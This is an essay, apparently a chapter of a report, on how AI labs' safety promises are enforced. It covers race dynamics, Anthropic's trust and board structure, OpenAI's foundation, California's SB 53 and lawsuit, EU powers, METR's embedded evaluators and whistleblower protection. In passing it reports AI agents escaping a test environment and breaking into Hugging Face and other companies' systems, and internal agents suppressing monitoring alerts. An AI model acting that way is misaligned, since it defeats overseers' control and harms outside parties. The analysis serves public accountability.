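The policy analyst Samuel Hammond believes that the leading US labs feel locked in a prisoner's dilemma with one another and, to a lesser extent, with China. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving disagrees. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that the situation is now so dangerous that nobody should be working to make frontier models more capable, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

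Irving is in effect disputing the scores in the game. If disaster is likely when two labs ship dangerous models, "both ship" might be worth −1 instead of 1, and shipping alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Holding would then be best whatever the rival did. Irving accepts that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. Mowshowitz was not yet persuaded, though within two weeks he had become much less sure of his own view.

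Amodei gives a more optimistic reason to doubt the dilemma, an effect he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If caution attracts staff and customers, a lab that holds alone may score more than 0. If it scored 1.5 and a lone shipper scored 2, a lab should hold even if it were certain that its rival would ship.

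OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this account. But OpenAI gave up fairly little by making that promise, and the evidence is less encouraging where caution reduces sales, as it does with Anthropic's biology filters. He also admits that Anthropic does more to raise other labs' safety standards when it leads, and that its lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals then join the race towards superintelligence as well as the one towards safer practices.

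Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, relays Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If that estimate is right, the leading American labs could all wait three months and still be ahead of China. Fear of falling behind China is therefore a poor argument against a short joint delay, though a better one against an indefinite pause. But a lab that waited three months alone could lose its lead over the other American labs.

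The belief that rivals would not stop is also convenient for a company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leader benefits from a general slowdown because it stays ahead. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he doubts that the companies in the race should police it.

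Rivals' behavior is an even weaker excuse because the rivals had made similar promises. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and quoted each company's earlier pledge to stop if it could not make its models safe. If all three had kept those pledges and strengthened them together, none would have had to stop alone. But the pledges had different triggers, so one lab could still have had to stop months before the others.

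OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's later delay did not depend on a rival's agreement, though OpenAI said its pause came at a "real competitive cost". A leading lab can evidently slow down alone for a few weeks. No leading lab has yet tried to do so for six months, which is long enough for a close rival to overtake it.

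## Can boards, laws or outside evaluators hold a lab to its word?

A lab can make a promise harder to break by letting someone else enforce it. Anthropic has given a group of trustees power over its board, California can fine a lab that ignores its own safety framework, and staff from METR now work inside Anthropic's offices. None of them can do much unless they learn of a problem in time and have the power to act on it.

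### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, UC Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to illustrate how this differs from an ordinary corporation. He says Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by rejecting it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered factors besides the price.

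Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that a public benefit corporation's legal form lets directors consider the public interest but doesn't make them accountable to the public. Directors can also choose to favor revenue. At a listed company, Delaware law lets only shareholders with at least $2 million of its shares sue over how directors balance profit and the public interest.

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to supply the missing accountability. Its five trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and to have no financial stake in the company. Most trusts look after money for someone, but this one is a "purpose trust", which its trustees manage for the sake of a stated aim, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains. The trustees hold a single special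 share that pays nothing and that they can't sell. It lets them choose directors:

| Seats on the board | Who fills them | Who can block the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The Trust | Nobody |
| Three | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% of the votes | The founders, in effect |
| One | The Trust nominates | The board's nominating committee, which must also consent to a removal |

The trustees can therefore count on three of the seven seats, one short of a majority. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) puts the number at four, but the founders are expected to control the committee that must approve the fourth.

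The founders have a place on that committee because of the Trust's own power. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust formally elects most of its board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

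### What the trustees could do about a launch

If the trustees heard that Anthropic was about to release a model its testers distrusted, they couldn't forbid the release. They also couldn't dismiss Dario Amodei, since NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found no such power in the prospectus. They could try to persuade the directors they had chosen, and replace any who refused to act. Gadinis doubts that this gives them much hold over management, because removing directors takes effort and the trustees might not be able to remove a majority.

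The effort also takes time, and labs make launch decisions in days. When Anthropic set up the Trust, it gave the trustees a right to advance notice of certain important board decisions. In its safety policy, Anthropic promises only to tell them promptly about some release decisions. The board's safety and risk committee is better placed to intervene before a launch. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

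The founders can also abolish the Trust if all seven agree and a majority of the voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "ally against the trustee" and neutralise its rights. A single founder who sided with the trustees could save the Trust, but the seven have worked together for years, and each owns a stake worth more than $20 billion.

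Anthropic argues that the arrangement keeps outside investors from overruling its mission, and on that point its case looks strong. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the 50.1% block, so an investor who wanted faster releases couldn't win a shareholder vote against them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the prospectus also warns that the company may make decisions that hurt its finances and share price. That warning will make it harder for investors who read it before buying to complain.

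The structure gives much less protection if the founders themselves come to prefer the launch. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and the structure largely leaves it to him and his co-founders to make sure of that. The trustees have not publicly overruled the founders on a release, perhaps because they saw no reason to or because they settled their disagreements in private.

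### OpenAI's board had the power and lost

OpenAI's directors used their formal power once, in November 2023, when they fired Sam Altman. They had no legal duty to increase profits, so nobody could formally stop them. But Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, campaigned for his return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He was back in five days, and two of the three outside directors who had fired him resigned.

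The OpenAI board's stated reason for firing Altman was a loss of confidence in him, not a dispute over a particular dangerous model. But the episode showed that directors can't easily enforce a decision that employees and investors refuse to accept. That weekend, Anthropic's general counsel assured worried customers that the same thing couldn't happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its Long-Term Benefit Trust, disagreed. Asked in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* whether it could, she said "Yes, I think we could" see it.

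Anthropic's staff now have far more to lose than OpenAI's did in 2023. NPR puts their combined equity at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees, though it is surely spread very unevenly. Many joined because they cared about safety, and some might back the trustees anyway. But a trustee who wanted to stop a valuable product would be asking them to accept a large personal loss.

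OpenAI changed its own structure in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation under a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. Because the non-profit was a charity, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could review the plan. They had warned the board that September that adequate safety measures had to come before any benefit to humanity, as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* reports. In the end they let the change go ahead on conditions:

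- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger than Anthropic's because the foundation can replace the whole board, and a named committee can stop a launch without replacing anyone. State officials are also watching. But when the change took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so the directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so it gains from any launch that raises OpenAI's value, whereas Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from Anthropic's launches.

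OpenAI has said it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns, and has not said that the committee forced the decision. The committee's power to halt a release is therefore still untested in public.

### How California turned frameworks into duties

Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) notes that California passed the first American law aimed at the developers of the most powerful AI models. The law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and largely leaves the content of the safety rules to the labs. A year before it passed, the governor vetoed a tougher bill that would have imposed safety and testing duties directly.

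The law applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, and handles risks from models that only its staff use. A company may change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

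The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a lab is following its framework. Labs must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

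The first public accusation that a lab had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI read the framework differently, denied the allegation and said it was confident it complied with the law.

Before 2026, OpenAI's interpretation of an awkward sentence in its own framework would have affected only its reputation. Since SB 53 took effect, a court could reject that interpretation. It is hard to say who would have won in court. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and OpenAI wrote the framework. But they are also reluctant to punish anyone for breaking an unclear rule. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so the Midas Project couldn't take the question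 to court itself.

The maximum penalty of $1 million would hardly have influenced the launch. By October, OpenAI was reporting revenue of $50 billion a year to investors, which is $1 million in under eleven minutes. A public finding that it had broken the law would probably hurt the company more, especially with business customers and before a share sale.

### The case California did bring

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Press accounts say the case relies on older and broader laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him blaming "an internal culture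 at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety.

That is close to an accusation that production pressure decided the matter, which he has yet to prove. In the complaint, he argues that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of agents escaping from the test environment before the attack, while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal messages, and if he can show that managers knew about those signs and carried on to save time, the case could produce better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any leak so far.

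OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, in a statement quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His first point is partly fair, since Claude models also broke into other companies' systems during tests, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's assurances were untrue.

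The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the risky practices. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Bonta spoke of 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, although a court could count violations differently. The order would matter much more than the penalties, because a company that defies a court order risks being held in contempt.

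Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The complaint cites the company's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a November research report on how supervision gets harder as models improve. According to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026), he also complains that OpenAI gave too little detail about dozens of other incidents. A lab's lawyers could conclude that it should publish less. California can counter that only if it punishes labs at least as severely for staying silent as for the bad news they disclose, which is one reason SB 53 requires incident reports.

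The suit came four months after the break-in, by which time OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice. So far, legal action has come after events at OpenAI and has not stopped any of them.

### Other governments

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it makes large developers publish and follow a safety framework. It gives them only 72 hours to report a serious incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

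The European Union has much greater powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that spells out how to meet the EU's safety duties, but Meta refused to sign. The Commission could in principle stop a launch in Europe, but by December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months.

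The US federal government has preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It therefore leaves a lab about as free as the 2023 White House commitments did.

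### Do enforceable promises shrink?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a lab can face a penalty if it publishes "we will stop training if the safeguards are not ready" and then carries on. A lab that publishes only "we will consider appropriate measures" has little to fear, even though it may be more dangerous.

Anthropic showed signs of this kind of caution in December 2025. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a separate compliance framework for California and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The company can therefore set ambitious goals in the policy while accepting legal duties in the framework. If an outsider catches Anthropic breaking the policy, which is better known, the company may not have broken the law unless it also misled people about it.

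Two months later, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause pledge. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the company gave other reasons, chiefly competition, and the penalty was too small to matter much to a company of its size. But lawyers tend to worry about any statement that a prosecutor or shareholder could quote, and a newly listed company has many more potential litigants.

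Legislators can limit the problem by deciding some of a framework's content themselves. SB 53 lists topics that every framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. The EU's code is more detailed. If a legislature does set a minimum, it may pick the wrong test and take years to correct it. California's public nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because a lab that endangered the public would be liable for what it did, regardless of what it had promised.

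### A compulsory wait

Amodei wants the law to make every leading American lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in capability research, so that people can examine the model before it helps build its successor. The more often a lab produces a better model, the more the wait slows it. If a lab trained one every 120 days, a 90-day wait would leave its capability researchers working with the previous model for three-quarters of the time. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would reduce that to about an eighth.

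The proposal has the advantage that nobody needs to prove a model dangerous. Anthropic and METR couldn't agree on whether the company had crossed a threshold defined by the speed of its research, but an inspector can check whether a lab has waited the required number of days. The proposal would also apply to rivals, so a careful lab would not fall behind by waiting, at least among American companies.

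An inspector would still need to know when training ended, and a lab could obscure that by continuing to adjust the model for weeks. A lab in a hurry could also label much of its ordinary work as safety research, which would be exempt from the wait. Enforcing the wait would therefore require inspectors inside the labs who could see which staff were using which model and for what.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

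METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 comes closest to that kind of inspection. Anthropic showed METR benchmark results for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and its own forecasts, and let METR interview its researchers. METR called the access unprecedented. It checked Anthropic's August risk report against this evidence and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

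Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report and used it heavily. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, but according to Infobae, METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence it had found most useful for those conclusions. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow progress. METR therefore told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

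Outside readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of what Anthropic removed could support several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Another expert who saw the same data might have reached a different estimate, and outsiders can't tell how different it would have been.

In his statement in ETV Bharat, McCandlish said the details of what was driving the speed-up were cut because they could help other developers go faster and because they were commercially sensitive. He called it a trade-off and said Anthropic was still assessing it. The safety reason is serious, since a report meant to warn about acceleration shouldn't cause more of it. But Anthropic would also want to hide the same details for profit, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed.

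METR had at least negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether METR's conclusions depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Without these disclosures, readers might have assumed that a thin report was complete.

Labs had withheld less from earlier reviewers, or at least less that mattered. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 to review, and METR thought the evidence was generally presented clearly (METR, 2026). That spring, METR also ran a trial assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions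 marked in the text.

A company can also keep evidence private by leaving it out of a report, without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see. METR saw some of this material but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. As evaluators get deeper access, more of what they learn will be secret. A lab can then truthfully say that it is more open with its reviewers, even as the public learns less about the reasons for their verdict.

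### Evaluators with a desk

Under new terms for embedded evaluators, announced on 15 October 2026, Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They may publish independent assessments without prior approval. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

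These terms are better than those of the autumn investigation, which McCandlish described as a separate project that began earlier. But much will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. "Privileged" normally means confidential communications with lawyers, and companies routinely bring in lawyers after an accident, so some of the most interesting documents about an incident might be off limits. Anthropic might also count details of how it speeds up its research as details of how its models are built.

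METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, so its income doesn't depend on a good review. Labs do give it model access and free usage, some of which it also uses for its own research and engineering. But METR still depends on labs for access. If an evaluator embarrassed one lab badly enough, others might be less willing to work with it, and it could hardly do its work without them. California or the EU could remove that dependence by giving accredited evaluators a legal right of access.

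METR can't stop a lab from releasing a model or continuing research, even with perfect access. It found flaws in Anthropic's February argument when customers were already using the model, and it found the company close to or past a threshold while the company continued its research. Its reports did lead Anthropic to promise its own analysis, and they gave legislators and journalists better evidence than rumours. The trustees now approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers and have at least some power over the board. METR's warnings might have more effect if the trustees read its unredacted reports and acted on them.

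### Protection for employees who speak up

Six evaluators among more than 5,000 employees will miss things that the employees see. SB 53 bars large developers from punishing certain staff for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company. These developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send each person who uses it an update on their response at least once a month.

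The main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would cover a tester who was overruled about a biological weapons evaluation, but it might not have covered Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic. A capabilities researcher could be the first to notice that a manager had switched off a monitor to save computing power, and she would have to work out whether the law covered her before deciding to speak.

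The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist. That is partly reasonable, because a newspaper, unlike the attorney general, can't check a claim about a dangerous capability without spreading it. But an employee would need to believe that the attorney general's staff could understand the report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in 2025 that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which should help.

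A ban on retaliation works slowly. An employee who is fired loses her unvested shares at once, but it may be years before she can prove she was fired for reporting a danger. Because shares in a lab like Anthropic are worth so much, a lab could do more for whistleblowers by promising in advance that those who report a danger in good faith will keep their equity.

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

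Other industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, chemical companies feared harsh new laws. In 1989 their American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and openness that every member had to adopt. For years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association didn't expel those that fell short.

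Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic releases from American chemical plants to test what the programme achieved. Companies whose plants were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join. Members also improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox concluded that such schemes are hard to keep effective without explicit penalties, because poor performers can join for the good name and change little.

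Dirtier companies may have had harder problems to solve, so the comparison doesn't prove that joining slowed them down. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later matched plants more carefully and still found that members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity. But in separate work, they found that members' plants had fewer accidents. One explanation is that an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, while pollution mostly hurts the neighbours. If labs behave the same way, the White House accord will do more to prevent embarrassing break-ins than to prevent harm to other people.

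American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other operators, spend days at each plant roughly every two years. INPO grades the plant and shares the result with the other operators' chief executives. Operators with poor grades can also pay more for insurance.

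Unlike the chemical association, INPO had the backing of a federal regulator that could close a plant. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about bad management for years, to little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors plainly that their senior managers were at fault. The company now had to answer INPO's criticism before the plant could reopen, and its leaders left.

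The title of Rees's book refers to nuclear operators' belief that a serious accident at any reactor could put them all out of business. AI labs also have some interest in one another's safety, since the Hugging Face break-in brought scrutiny on the whole industry. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so they lost nothing by teaching one another how to run a reactor. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and Anthropic gives the risk of helping rivals as one reason for its redactions.

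An evaluator can be useful without publishing its findings. INPO also keeps its plant evaluations from the public, but they reach the regulator and people who can raise an operator's insurance bill or replace its managers. Anthropic could likewise show the evidence it cut from METR's report to a regulator with the power to act on it, without showing it to OpenAI.
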